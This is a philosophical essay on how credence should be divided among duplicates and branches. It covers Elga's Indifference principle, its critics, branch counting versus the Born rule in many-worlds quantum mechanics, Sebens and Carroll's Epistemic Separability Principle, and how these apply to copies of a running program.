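Elga's argument for Indifference starts with a case in which researchers duplicate Al and his surroundings while he sleeps. Al knows the plan in advance, and in the morning he and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga then has the researchers toss a coin during the night that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They duplicate Al however it lands, so the toss should not affect his opinion about who he is.

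When Al wakes, there are four possibilities, which combine heads (H) or tails (T) with being Al (A) or the duplicate (D). Elga makes three claims about the credences Al should have:

1. His credence in heads is 10%.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, is 10%.
3. His credence in heads, given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, is 10%.

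Let p be Al's credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, the toss and his identity are independent, so HA has a credence of 0.1p and TD has 0.9(1 − p). The third claim then requires

$$\frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p+0.9\,(1-p)}=0.1$$

which is true only if p = 1/2.

The third claim is the controversial one, and Elga supports it with a variant called Coma. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let only Al wake and put the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they let only the duplicate wake. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Elga argues that this person has neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss, so his credence in heads should still be 10%. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be sure the coin had landed heads and relieved to have avoided the coma. But Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke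 would feel this relief, even though there was a 90% chance that it would be the duplicate.

In an appendix, Elga extends the argument to agents who are uncertain about many other things. He takes any two similar predicaments and considers the agent's credences on the assumption that it is in one or the other.

### Indifference as a formula

Elga states the principle in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. Suppose a world w contains N(w) instances of a program whose memories and inputs match, and a hypothesis h is true of N_h(w) of them. An instance that knows it is one of these should have the credence

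$$\mathrm{Cr}(h\mid w)=\frac{N_h(w)}{N(w)}$$

In the earlier two-stage copying, an instance's credence that it is on machine 1 should therefore be 1/2 after the first copying and 1/3 after the second. If the instance is unsure whether the second copying has happened, and gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, it should average the two figures and get 5/12. Indifference determines only how to divide credence within each world, not how probable each world is.

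New input changes which instances match. Suppose that after both copyings the instance on machine 3 receives a message that the others don't. The other two can now rule out being on machine 3, and their credence for machine 1 returns to 1/2. Under inherited weight, which gave the three machines 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, that credence would rise to 2/3.

The order of copying does not appear in the formula, and a defender of inherited weight must reject the third claim in Elga's argument. Suppose the operator also tosses a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and an instance learns that either the coin landed heads and it is on machine 1, or the coin landed tails and it is on machine 2. With inherited weights, its credence in heads should rise from 1/10 to 2/11. Elga would say it should stay at 1/10.

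Because only the number of copies matters, anyone who can make duplicates can manipulate what an agent ought to believe. Dr. Evil could protect himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. He should then be confident that he is one of them and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga admits that this "brain race" makes him uncomfortable. An agent who follows Indifference may also accept a losing series of bets, since its credence about who it is drops predictably when it is duplicated.

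### Does the third claim presuppose the conclusion?

*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) argues that Elga's reasoning is circular. In their view, the person who wakes in Coma has lost relevant information, because he is no longer sure that he is Al, and gained some, because he now knows that his identity is perfectly correlated with the toss. If he started with 90% credence that he was Al, his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he started with 50% credence that he was Al, which is what Elga wants to prove. Elga replied by email that one can accept the third claim as an undefended premise if it is credible independently of Indifference. He thinks it is. Azhar and colleagues disagree, though they still consider Indifference reasonable to adopt when there is no reason for unequal credences.

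One can try to support the claim independently by imagining a thousand runs of Coma. Only one person wakes in each run, and about a hundred of them would wake after heads, so a credence of 50% in heads looks badly wrong. But someone who thinks he is nine times as likely to be Al can object that this tally counts mornings when Al wakes and mornings when the duplicate wakes equally. Whether to count them equally is close to the point in dispute, so the tally will mainly persuade people who already find equal treatment natural.

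### Can symmetry give a number?

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts that Al should treat "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" alike, but denies that he must give each a credence of 1/2. Weatherson distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because he has good reason to give each of the 37 slots a probability of 1/37. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody has a comparable reason for a precise probability. Weatherson thinks Al's identity is uncertain too, and he represents such uncertainty by a range of probabilities. Al might give both hypotheses the same range, say 0.2 to 0.8.

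That range makes Al's credence about the coin uncertain too. When he wakes in Coma, his credence in heads could be anything from about 3% to 31%. Weatherson compares this to the case of Jane, who knows that her neighbour Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die matched the winning horse. She knows nothing about the horses, so her opinion about the die becomes as vague as her opinion about the race.

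*Confirmation in a Branching World* (Bradley 2010) finds it odd that the coin should become uncertain in this way, since Al knows as much about it after waking as before. Bradley adds that a known chance of 10% is a reason to keep a credence of 10% unless something defeats that reason. But Jane also knew the chances for Mack's die, and learning that it matched the winner still unsettled her. Bradley has better answers to two of Weatherson's other objections. Weatherson suggests that stray sensations on waking might be evidence about the toss, but Bradley points out that the duplicate would have had the same sensations. Weatherson also notes that, on some theories, what counts as evidence depends on facts outside the mind, so Al's evidence might differ from the duplicate's. Bradley replies that Elga can allow this and still hold that credences should depend on subjective states, which the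 two share.

Weatherson also raises a problem with infinitely many duplicates. Suppose Morgan's duplicates are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Under Indifference, her credence that she has any particular number is zero, yet she is certain that she has one of them. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. In another of Weatherson's cases, an infinity of duplicates is possible but has zero probability, and two natural calculations of the agent's probability of torture still disagree, with one giving 1/6 and the other more than 1/2. Both cases need duplication with no upper limit, and any real computer can hold only so many instances, so they are a weaker objection to equal counting for programs than to Indifference as a universal principle.

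A program also avoids Weatherson's puzzle, in which a thousand duplicates are in a row of rooms whose colours change so gradually that nobody can tell neighbouring rooms apart. If people should give equal credence to being in either of two rooms they can't tell apart, then credence must be equal along the whole row, and someone in a green room ends up giving equal credence to being in a red one. Digital memories either match exactly or they don't, so no such chain arises.

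### Adlam's case against any rule

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) denies that rationality requires any particular division of credence among duplicates. When we give equal probabilities to the faces of a die, we are guessing that the throwing process is symmetrical, and we can test that guess. But when Al is duplicated, no physical process places him in one body rather than the other. On Adlam's view, there are no further facts beyond those about both bodies for a probability to track.

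Adlam imagines five copies of a person whose original body is destroyed. Experimenters randomly assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then keep them in comas for a year, feeding each in proportion to its number. On waking, each copy bets on which number it was given, without knowing its mass. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they weight each copy's winnings by its mass, they should all bet on 10. Adlam concludes that the credences a betting argument supports simply reflect the caring weights it assumes.

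The philosopher David Builes has defended a version of Indifference against this kind of doubt, and Adlam answers two of his arguments. Builes argues that none of the usual reasons for favouring one hypothesis, such as simplicity, could favour one duplicate's predicament over another's. Adlam replies that this would be equally true if we divided the possibilities by mass instead of by person, so we cannot use the lack of reasons to choose between the divisions. Builes also argues that if Al leaned towards thinking he was Al, his duplicate would lean towards thinking the same of himself, and the two would disagree despite having the same evidence. Adlam answers that such disagreement is a fault only if there is a uniquely rational credence.

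Her argument is strong against Elga's claim that equal credence is compulsory, but it is equally strong against treating inherited weight or any other rule as compulsory. Equal counting can still be a sensible default for instances on similar machines, where it is hard to name any difference that would justify favouring one.

### The same reasoning applied to branches

Elga's argument applies however the duplicates came about. Suppose Alice prepares a particle so that up has weight 0.9 and down has weight 0.1, and keeps her eyes closed while her device measures it. If we stipulate one branch for each result, she has two successors in the same universe with the same experience. Indifference assigns each result a credence of 1/2, while the Born rule assigns 0.9 to up. Over a long run of such measurements, someone who counts copies equally should expect about half the results to be up, but real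 experimenters find about nine in ten.

Wallace and Saunders object that under simple branch counting, a later measurement that adds branches can change the probability of an earlier result. In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja proposes a rule called Indexed Branch-Counting that avoids this problem. The rule applies when an agent observes a result. If n branches are consistent with her evidence at that moment, and the result occurs in m of them, her credence in it should be m/n.

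In one version of Once-or-Twice, a second measurement follows only if the first result is up. If Alice looks after the first measurement, there are two branches, and her credence in up should be 1/2. Once she has seen the result, later branching does not affect her opinion of it. If she keeps her eyes closed until after the second measurement, there are three branches, two of which have up as the first result, and her credence that the first result was up should be 2/3. The branches are the same in both cases, but Khawaja thinks that credences about one's own location, unlike physical chances, can reasonably depend on when one looks.

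### The argument from accuracy

Khawaja's first argument treats credences as attempts to be close to the truth, and it has three premises. First, an agent should measure a credence's error at the time of observation, because that is when a theory is tested. Second, she should add up the errors of all her successors without weighting them. Third, she should choose the credence that minimizes the total. Khawaja measures error by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the credence and the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

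In the case where Alice looks late, a credence of x in up has an error of (1 − x)² for each of the two successors on up branches and x² for the one on the down branch. The total is

$$2(1-x)^2+x^2$$

which is smallest at x = 2/3, where it equals 2/3. A credence of 1/2 gives a total of 3/4. But suppose the first measurement gave up and down equal weight and so did the second. If we multiply each successor's error by her branch weight, the total becomes ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is smallest at 1/2. The argument therefore depends on leaving the errors unweighted.

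Khawaja defends counting successors equally by asking why the error or pain of a successor with less branch weight would matter less. Branch weight makes no difference to how pain feels. A rule that cares in proportion to weight could require an agent to accept unbearable pain for millions of low-weight successors to benefit a handful of high-weight ones. Greaves accepts care in proportion to weight as a basic requirement of rationality, while Khawaja considers this consequence unacceptable. They disagree about how much to care about each successor, and, as Adlam would expect, settling that also settles the credences.

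The argument is harder to reject for copied programs. After the two-stage copying, the unweighted total error is smallest when each instance assigns a credence of 1/3 to being on machine 1. Inherited weight would count the error of the instance on machine 1 twice as heavily as that of either other instance, but copied programs have no amplitudes to justify the difference.

### The argument from exchangeability

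The second argument starts from the statistical principle that if a coin's tosses are exchangeable, an agent's credence in a sequence depends on how many heads it contains, not on their order. Khawaja applies this principle to assignments of observers to branches. The argument assumes that Alice knows how many branches contain each result, and that she should give equal credence to any two assignments that put the same number of observers on branches with each result.

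Three observers can be assigned to three branches, one per branch, in six ways. Every assignment puts two observers on up branches and one on the down branch, so each assignment gets a credence of 1/6. Alice is on an up branch in four of the six, so her credence in up should be 2/3.

Exchangeability is weaker than a general principle of indifference, as Khawaja says, but in this setting every assignment has the same frequencies, so exchangeability requires equal credence in all of them. A defender of the Born rule will reject that, because moving Alice from a light branch to a heavy one changes her branch's weight, which the Born rule treats as relevant. Khawaja replies that knowledge of frequencies overrides other considerations. If you learn that half of the next ten throws of a fair die will be threes, you should expect a three on the next throw with probability 1/2, despite the die's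 symmetry. An Everettian always has such knowledge about her successors. But the die example works because we have no reason to think the next throw is special among the ten, whereas the two sides disagree about whether Alice has a reason to favour some branches.

### What an equal counter must say about Everett

Someone who counts every branch equally has to treat laboratory results as evidence against the many-worlds interpretation. Bradley explains how a result can count against the theory even though every result occurs in some branch. When Alice sees the result "up", she learns that it occurs in her own branch, and the theory has to give a credence for that. He restricts his analysis to branches of equal weight, where many worlds and a theory with one random outcome both assign the result a probability of 1/2, so it favours neither.

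With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the measurements are no longer neutral evidence for someone who counts branches. The one-world theory gives any particular sequence of nine ups and one down a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, while branch counting gives it 1/1,024. Such a sequence therefore favours the one-world theory by about 40 to 1, and a sequence of a hundred measurements with 90 ups favours it by about 10¹⁶ to 1. Assigning a different number of branches to each result would not help in general. Khawaja argues that the ratio of branches depends on how the detector can register each result and not on the amplitudes, whereas the observed frequencies change whenever an experimenter prepares the particles differently.

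Everettians who want to derive the Born rule from rationality have to show that counting branches is irrational. If counting is permissible, their derivation fails, so Khawaja does not need to show that everyone must count. Many Everettians reply that there is no definite number of branches to count. Khawaja disputes both this claim and Saunders's attempt to define branches so that counting them gives the Born rule.

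The measured frequencies refute the combination of branch counting and many worlds, but they don't refute counting copied programs equally. Someone who counts copies equally can reject many worlds. If she accepts it, she needs a reason to count copies equally but weight branches by squared amplitude. Sebens and Carroll claim to derive both practices from a single principle.

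## Sebens and Carroll: one principle for branches and for copies

In Once-or-Twice, someone who counts branches equally should give "down" a credence of 1/2 once Alice's device has measured her particle, and 1/3 once Bob's device has measured his. Alice has not looked at anything in the meantime, and neither she nor her detector has changed. Sebens and Carroll think the drop is a mistake because it makes Alice's opinion about her own detector depend on Bob's detector. They accept that credences can change without new evidence in other cases, such as when someone duplicates Dr. Evil.

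They turn this complaint into a rule, the Epistemic Separability Principle (ESP). Take a set S of subsystems that together contain every observer in the universe U whose experience matches yours. Your credence that you are in a particular subsystem X should then be the same in every possible universe that contains those subsystems in exactly the same states and has no matching observers outside them:

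$$P(X\mid U)=P(X\mid S)$$

Dr. Evil's credence that he is on the moon should not depend on what is happening in the Earth's core or on Neptune. The exceptions are an earthquake that shakes the duplicate's floor, which would give the two men different experiences, and a third battlestation on Neptune with another duplicate inside.

To apply ESP to branches, one needs a way to describe Alice and her detector without the rest of the universe. Physicists use a reduced density matrix, which they calculate from the full quantum state by averaging over everything else. After decoherence, the matrix for Alice and her detector is in effect a weighted list:

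$$\rho_{AD}=\tfrac12\,|\text{ready},\uparrow\rangle\langle\text{ready},\uparrow|+\tfrac12\,|\text{ready},\downarrow\rangle\langle\text{ready},\downarrow|$$

"Ready" means that Alice has not yet registered a result. Bob's measurement turns two branches of the universal state into three but does not change this matrix. Under the quantum form of the principle, ESP-QM, Alice's credence that her detector registered a given result depends only on the matrix for herself and the detector. Her credence in "down" must therefore be the same before and after Bob's measurement. Showing that this credence should be 1/2 takes a further argument.

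### Two displays and three

Suppose Alice's particle has equal amplitudes for up and down, and two displays respond to the measurement. The first shows the spin. The second shows a heart if the spin is up and a diamond if it is down. In an alternative arrangement, an engineer has reversed the wiring of the second display, so it shows a diamond for up and a heart for down.

The matrix for Alice and the first display is the same in both arrangements, so by ESP-QM her credence in "down" is the same too. The matrix for Alice and the second display is also the same, because the heart has a weight of 1/2 either way, so her credence in "heart" is the same. But "heart" accompanies "up" in the first arrangement and "down" in the second. Writing P₁ and P₂ for her credences in the two arrangements, we get

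$$P_1(\uparrow)=P_1(\heartsuit)=P_2(\heartsuit)=P_2(\downarrow)=P_1(\downarrow)$$

Up and down are the only possibilities, so each gets credence 1/2. The second equality in the argument requires equal amplitudes. If up had weight 0.9, reversing the wiring would reduce the heart's weight from 0.9 to 0.1, and ESP-QM would no longer equate credences across the two arrangements.

Sebens and Carroll consider a particle with weight 2/3 on up and 1/3 on down. They use three displays and two arrangements, α and β, each with three branches of weight 1/3.

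| Branch | Display 1 | Display 2 | Display 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, first | up | diamond | club |
| α, second | up | heart | spade |
| α, third | down | heart | club |
| β, first | up | heart | club |
| β, second | up | heart | club |
| β, third | down | diamond | spade |

The first two branches of β differ only in their surroundings. Alice and any one display together have the same matrix in α as in β (for example, "diamond" has weight 1/3 in both), so her credences in "down", "diamond" and "spade" are also the same in both. These three results must have equal credence because in β they all occur on a single branch. But in α each occurs on a different branch, so the three branches of α must have equal credence. Each gets 1/3, so down gets 1/3 and up gets 2/3. If Alice uses only the first display, and up has a single branch, the matrix for her and that display is still the same, so ESP-QM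 gives the same credences for down and up.

The same method works for any weights that are exact fractions, and Sebens and Carroll extend it to other weights by assuming that small changes in amplitude make only small changes in credence. In Once-or-Twice, it gives 1/4 to each of the two up branches and 1/2 to the down branch. This is because another device could split the down branch in two without affecting the matrix for Alice and her detector, and there would then be four branches of equal weight, two of them down.

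Deutsch and Wallace also divide a heavy result into equal parts, Deutsch with his auxiliary system and Wallace to compare acts C and D. But their arguments concern what Alice should prefer before the measurement, whereas ESP concerns what she should believe after it, with no assumption about her preferences. Sebens and Carroll say that their mathematics is closest to an earlier derivation by the physicist Wojciech Zurek.

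### Swapping two laboratories

ESP alone would let Dr. Evil divide his credence between the moon and the Earth however he liked, as long as distant events didn't affect the division. Strong ESP adds that rotating a subsystem, moving it elsewhere or shifting it in time shouldn't change the credence for being in it. Sebens and Carroll accept the consequence that if the philosophers scan Dr. Evil's battlestation today and will certainly build the replica next week, he should already start to doubt what day it is.

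The proof of equal credence for duplicates is now very short. Let X be the lunar battlestation, with Dr. Evil inside, and let Y be the replica on Earth. Move X to where Y was and Y to where X was. If their contents are in identical physical states, the universe after the swap is the universe we started with. By Strong ESP, the credence for being in X equals the credence for being in the relocated X, and the relocated X simply is Y. So

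$$P(X\mid U)=P(Y\mid U)=\tfrac12$$

With more duplicates, we can swap them two at a time to show that the agent should give equal credence to being each one. Elga had used coin tosses to argue for the same conclusion, and Sebens and Carroll think his argument tacitly relies on something like the Epistemic Separability Principle (ESP).

For the two-stage copying of a program, this gives each of the three machines a credence of 1/3, as equal counting does, but only if the machines are in identical physical states. That condition is stronger than Elga's. Two instances can have identical memory contents while the atoms in their chips are arranged differently. Swapping them would then produce a slightly different universe, and the proof would fail. The proof would need the further assumption that physical differences with no effect on the computation are also irrelevant to credence. That assumption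 is plausible for two machines of the same model, but it doesn't follow from Strong ESP.

The swap also fails for branches of unequal weight. Sebens and Carroll treat a branch's weight as part of its state, because the overall state can't be reconstructed without it. No rotation, relocation or delay turns a branch of weight 1/4 into one of weight 1/2. When the weights are equal, the swap works, and the Born rule and equal counting agree.

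### Beauty's awakenings

The difference between a new branch and a copy within a branch is clearest in two quantum versions of Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes without knowing what day it is. In Two-Branch-Beauty, she goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter measures a particle with equal weights for up and down. If the result is up, the experimenter wakes her on Monday and then erases her memory of that day, so she wakes on Tuesday again remembering nothing after Sunday. If the result is down, she wakes on Monday and keeps her memory.

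Beauty has three awakenings at which Sunday is the last day she remembers. Two are on Monday, one in each branch, and the branches have equal weight, so these two are equally credible by the argument with the two displays. The third is on Tuesday in the up branch. If we idealise Beauty's physical state as the same on both days, it differs from the Monday awakening in that branch only by a shift in time, so those two are equally credible by Strong ESP. Each awakening therefore has a credence of 1/3, and since two of them are in the up branch, Beauty's credence in "up" should be 2/3. Sebens and Carroll do not think this violates the Born rule. In their view, the rule correctly measures the uncertainty that comes from the particle, and Beauty has a further uncertainty because her experience occurs twice in one branch.

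Three-Branch-Beauty also has three possible awakenings. If the first particle is up, the experimenter measures a second one and wakes Beauty on Monday if it is up or on Tuesday if it is down. If the first particle is down, she wakes on Monday. Nobody tampers with her memory. Strong ESP allows us to shift the Tuesday awakening back to Monday, which turns this case into Once-or-Twice. The credences are 1/4 for each of the two awakenings after up and 1/2 for the one after down.

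Someone who counts awakenings would answer 2/3 for "up" in both cases. The answers differ under Strong ESP because the second measurement divides the up branch's weight between two new branches, while the second awakening leaves that weight undivided, so Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty are both in a branch of weight 1/2.

### The combined rule

Sebens and Carroll put all this into one formula. Give each matching observer a weight $w_i$ equal to the full weight of her branch, no matter how many others share it. The credence for being observer i is her share of the total:

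$$P(O_i\mid U)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This rule reduces to the Born rule when each branch has one observer, and to equal counting when all the observers are on one branch. The weights need not add up to one.

| Case | Weights | Sum | Credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once-or-Twice | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Three-Branch-Beauty | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Two-Branch-Beauty | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
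| Program copied twice in a branch of weight w | w, w, w | 3w | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Branching therefore conserves the total weight, while copying increases it. The image of a road forking into narrower roads fits branching but not the copying of a program, so on this theory the analogy with branches doesn't support inherited weight.

The growth of the sum affects the credences of programs whose copying depends on a quantum event. Suppose a quantum random-number generator yields 0 or 1 with equal weight, and an operator makes nine copies of a program if the result is 1. The branch with result 1 then contains ten matching instances and the branch with result 0 contains one, each with weight 1/2. The weights add up to 5.5, of which 5 belongs to the branch with result 1, so an instance that knows the plan but not the result should give "1" a credence of 10/11. An engineer who hasn't been duplicated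 and hasn't seen the result should give it 1/2.

Sebens and Carroll also use the formula to answer a question that the physicist Don Page had raised about very large universes. If a single branch contains several observers with identical experiences, and each is about to measure a different particle, the Born rule gives a probability for each particle but none for "my result will be up". Sebens and Carroll average the Born probabilities, weighting each by the credence for being that observer. With two observers, equal credence in being either, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for "up", the average is 0.7.

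The formula breaks down if the total weight is infinite. Suppose the number of matching observers on a branch grows as $e^{\omega t}$ while the branch's amplitude shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t}$. The weight shrinks as $e^{-2\gamma t}$, so the total contribution is

$$\int e^{(\omega-2\gamma)t}\,dt$$

which stays finite over endless time only if γ is greater than ω/2. Sebens and Carroll have inflationary cosmology in mind, where populations might grow in this way.

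### Vaidman's measure of existence

Sebens and Carroll note that Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman had proposed essentially the same formula in 2013. Vaidman, too, wants an uncertain agent to bet in proportion to each world's "measure of existence", his term for weight. But in *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2025), he explains that he doesn't accept Sebens and Carroll's proof.

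Vaidman begins with a classical case from David Albert. A faulty transporter makes two Captain Kirks on a planet's surface, one dressed in blue and one in green, and neither has opened his eyes yet. Vaidman defines a Kirk's probability of wearing blue as the amount he would pay for a bet that returns a dollar if he is. A stranger who can see the outfits might offer this bet only to the Kirk in green, so a sensible Kirk would refuse to pay the obvious price of fifty cents. Vaidman therefore lets each Kirk secretly choose which colour to bet on, which makes fifty cents a fair price. Since both Kirks are in the same mental state, they will presumably choose the same colour, and one of them will win. The price is fair if their gains and losses count equally, so the bet gives the probability of 0.5 a precise meaning without giving an independent reason for it.

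In the quantum version, a spin measurement determines the colour of Kirk's outfit, and he arrives in the same place either way. Vaidman holds that until Kirk opens his eyes there is only one Kirk, whose outfit is in a superposition of blue and green, and that he has no location among the branches to be uncertain about. If the measurement also sends him left or right, there are two Kirks, because someone could tell them apart by their positions.

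Elga's principle would then give each Kirk 1/2 whatever the amplitudes. Vaidman replies that identical experiences don't justify equal credence unless there is also no reason to favour either location. Local actions could make the two Kirks and their surroundings alike in every respect except the size of the amplitude, and he counts that difference as a reason to favour one location. He then relies on locality to derive the Born rule. Gao (2025), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Ground the Born Rule?*, sets out a proof of this kind that Vaidman published with Kelvin McQueen in 2019. A particle is in an equal superposition of three places, with an identical observer at each, and by symmetry each observer has a credence of 1/3 that the particle is where he is. Someone then redirects the parts of the wave at the second and third places. Nothing has changed at the first place, so the credence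 there must still be 1/3, even though the symmetry has gone.

Vaidman similarly requires that when an agent in one place splits into several nearby, the successors' credences add up to the original agent's. He applies this to quantum splitting, where the amplitude divides as well. But duplicating the left-hand Kirk with an ordinary copying machine is also a local act. If it can't affect the right-hand Kirk's credence, the two Kirks on the left must share 1/2, which is inherited weight. The 2013 formula instead gives each of the three Kirks 1/3 when they are all in one world. I think locality is too weak to settle the classical case, because a right-hand Kirk who knew the copying schedule in advance can revise his credence without receiving any signal.

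### Is there anyone to be uncertain?

Vaidman's objection to the quantum version of Albert's case applies equally to Alice, who stands in the same spot on both branches until she looks. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty...*, had pressed it directly against Sebens and Carroll. After the measurement, one can write the state in two ways that are mathematically the same:

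$$|\text{Alice}\rangle\big(|\uparrow\rangle|E_1\rangle+|\downarrow\rangle|E_2\rangle\big)=|\text{Alice}\rangle|\uparrow\rangle|E_1\rangle+|\text{Alice}\rangle|\downarrow\rangle|E_2\rangle$$

Alice's name appears once on the left and twice on the right. Kent asks what justifies saying there are two Alices, when it is coherent and simpler to say there is one, who has not yet interacted with the result. He also asks how there can be a fact about which branch she is in if the division into branches is a matter of convenience. Finally, he asks exactly when a distant measurement would split her. An instant split would need a preferred standard of simultaneity, which relativity doesn't supply.

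Sebens and Carroll acknowledge both ways of writing the state and choose the second. They argue that treating each system as branching separately is arbitrary. A small part of a detector might stay in the same state on every branch, so whether it had branched would depend on whether we described it alone or as part of the detector. They accept that events in the Andromeda galaxy constantly split people on Earth, and suggest that the number of observers may depend on one's frame of reference although the credences do not. They list this choice among the parts of their theory that need more work.

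Gao (2025), in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, argues that the choice undermines the derivation. Alice and a faraway Bb each hold one of two particles whose spins are certain to be opposite. When Alice measures hers, Bob splits too. Within each branch his particle has a definite spin, and Gao objects that this local state contains no factor of 1/2 for ESP to use. But Bob doesn't know which branch he is in. Under ESP, he must consider every subsystem where he might be, and the matrix for Bob and his particle across both branches still contains both factors of 1/2. Gao instead uses the matrix for a single branch, which Bob could use only if he already knew which branch he was in.

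Gao (2026) raises a more radical objection in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?* On Gao's account, an observer is in a particular branch only if her physical state includes a record of the outcome, and she is uncertain only if she doesn't know the outcome. The record must therefore be in one part of her, a "memory module", and the uncertainty in another, a "decision module". The memory module has no beliefs, so it can't be uncertain. The decision module is in the same state on every branch, so there is no fact about which branch it is in. If the modules exchange information, the uncertainty ends, and if they don't, Gao denies that they form one agent.

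Gao extends the argument to Vaidman's sleeping pill, treating the room around the sleeper as another memory module and claiming that the sleeper and room together know which branch they are in. This uses "know" very loosely. A woman with a sealed letter in her pocket doesn't know what it says, even though there is a fact about which letter it is. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (Baxter 2026) makes the point by comparing many-worlds with a theory in which only one outcome occurs. In the single-outcome theory, a sleeper who wakes beside a sealed record of the result can plainly be uncertain about it. In many-worlds, each sleeper also wakes beside a sealed record, and the existence of the other sleeper doesn't reveal what hers contains. Baxter's reply explains how the sleeper can be uncertain, but it doesn't derive the probabilities, because Baxter adopts the Born rule as a postulate.

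These objections do little to weaken the part of the theory that deals with classical copies. Two instances of an agent with matching memories run on machines in different places, and Gao allows that a subject's location is a physical fact about it. If Gao or Kent is right, Sebens and Carroll's derivation of the Born rule fails, but the swap argument for copies survives.

### Does the principle assume what it explains?

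ESP doesn't apply to changes that create matching observers outside the chosen subsystems. Without this restriction, it would give the wrong credences for copies. Suppose a program runs on machines 1 and 2, with a credence of 1/2 for each, and an operator copies it onto machine 3. Machines 1 and 2 haven't changed, so an unrestricted ESP would keep the credence for each at 1/2 and leave none for machine 3.

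Yet Bob's measurement in Once-or-Twice also adds an observer, and Sebens and Carroll do apply ESP there. In *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017), Tappenden finds it odd to say that nothing happens to Alice when she goes from two copies to three, and he expects critics to say that Sebens and Carroll have "simply stipulated" the result they want.

The restriction itself is not open to that objection, because it treats branching and classical copying differently without mentioning branches. In Once-or-Twice, the subsystems are the up and down parts of the matrix for Alice and her detector. All three Alices are inside them, and Bob's measurement leaves both parts unchanged. Classical copying can't keep every copy inside the chosen subsystems and also leave those subsystems unchanged. If machine 3 is outside them, the restriction applies. If it is inside one of them, such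 as the room that also contains machine 2, the state of that room has changed.

The contestable assumption is that the reduced density matrix contains everything about Alice and her detector that should affect her credence. The matrix doesn't record how many branches of the universal state contain each result, and a branch counter thinks that number matters. Dawid and Friederich (2019) attack this step in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*. They deny that ESP-QM is just a less general version of ESP. They argue that only the empirical success of quantum mechanics, including its use of the Born rule, can motivate ESP-QM. If they are right, nobody can use ESP-QM to derive the Born rule.

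Sebens and Carroll anticipate part of this. Textbooks justify the reduced density matrix on the grounds that it yields the correct measurement statistics, but relying on that here would make the derivation circular, so Sebens and Carroll offer two other reasons. The subsystems' matrices, together with facts about how the subsystems are connected, determine the state of the whole, and each subsystem's matrix determines how that subsystem will evolve while nothing interferes with it. Neither reason relies on probability, but Sebens and Carroll concede that they haven't shown that the matrix is the only way to describe a subsystem. A companion paper, Carroll and Sebens (2014), *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*, doesn't use the matrix and assumes directly that changes to the environment don't affect credences, which a branch counter would also reject. Sebens and Carroll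 call their derivation provisional, and that seems right. ESP-QM expresses a reasonable view about what is irrelevant to Alice, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the number of Alices is relevant.

Tappenden tries to give ESP a deeper basis by proposing that brains in exactly the same state share a single mind. On this view there is only one Alice until she looks. Bob's measurement increases the number of her bodies from two to three but doesn't add a person. Likewise, if philosophers make two duplicates of Dr. Evil on Earth, he is one person with three bodies. When he opens the door, he will divide into one person who sees the moon and has one body, and another who sees the Earth and has two. Tappenden argues that the credences are still those Elga would assign, with 2/3 for the Earth. The proposal explains why the extra Alice makes no difference, but it is much more controversial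 than the principle it supports.

Sebens and Carroll's explanation of why copies need separate treatment also has a gap. They say that the restriction prevents new copies from getting zero credence, and that branches don't have this problem because the two up branches can share the 1/2 that belonged to one. But machines 2 and 3 could share machine 2's half in the same way, which would give inherited weight without leaving any instance at zero.

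Only the swap rules this out. If machines 1 and 3 are in identical states, exchanging them changes nothing, so Strong ESP requires equal credence for each, even though one instance is the original and the other is a copy of a copy. Under ESP, an instance's history counts as part of the irrelevant rest of the universe. A defender of inherited weight has to say that an instance's origin is relevant to the credence for being it, even when nothing in its present state reveals that origin.

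Strong ESP gives no guidance when the present states differ. If machine 1 has circuits twice as thick as machine 3's, exchanging the machines produces a different universe, and someone could treat the extra matter as a reason for greater credence, much as Vaidman treats the amplitude.

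## Weighting a copy by its physical size or ease of description

A branch's squared amplitude can be large or small, whereas equal counting gives every running instance of a program the same weight. Some writers have looked for a similar graded quantity for classical copies. The main candidates are the amount of matter that runs an instance and the number of bits needed to specify its location. On either view, a copy on a machine with thick circuits might count for more than one on a machine with thin circuits.

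### Brains that divide through their thickness

*Where Physics Meets Experience* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) tells a story about the Ebborians, whose brains are flat like sheets of paper. The circuits run only along the sheet, so the sheet can split through its thickness into two thinner ones that both work. Ebborians reproduce this way and stay conscious while they divide. Each new sheet slowly grows thick enough to divide again.

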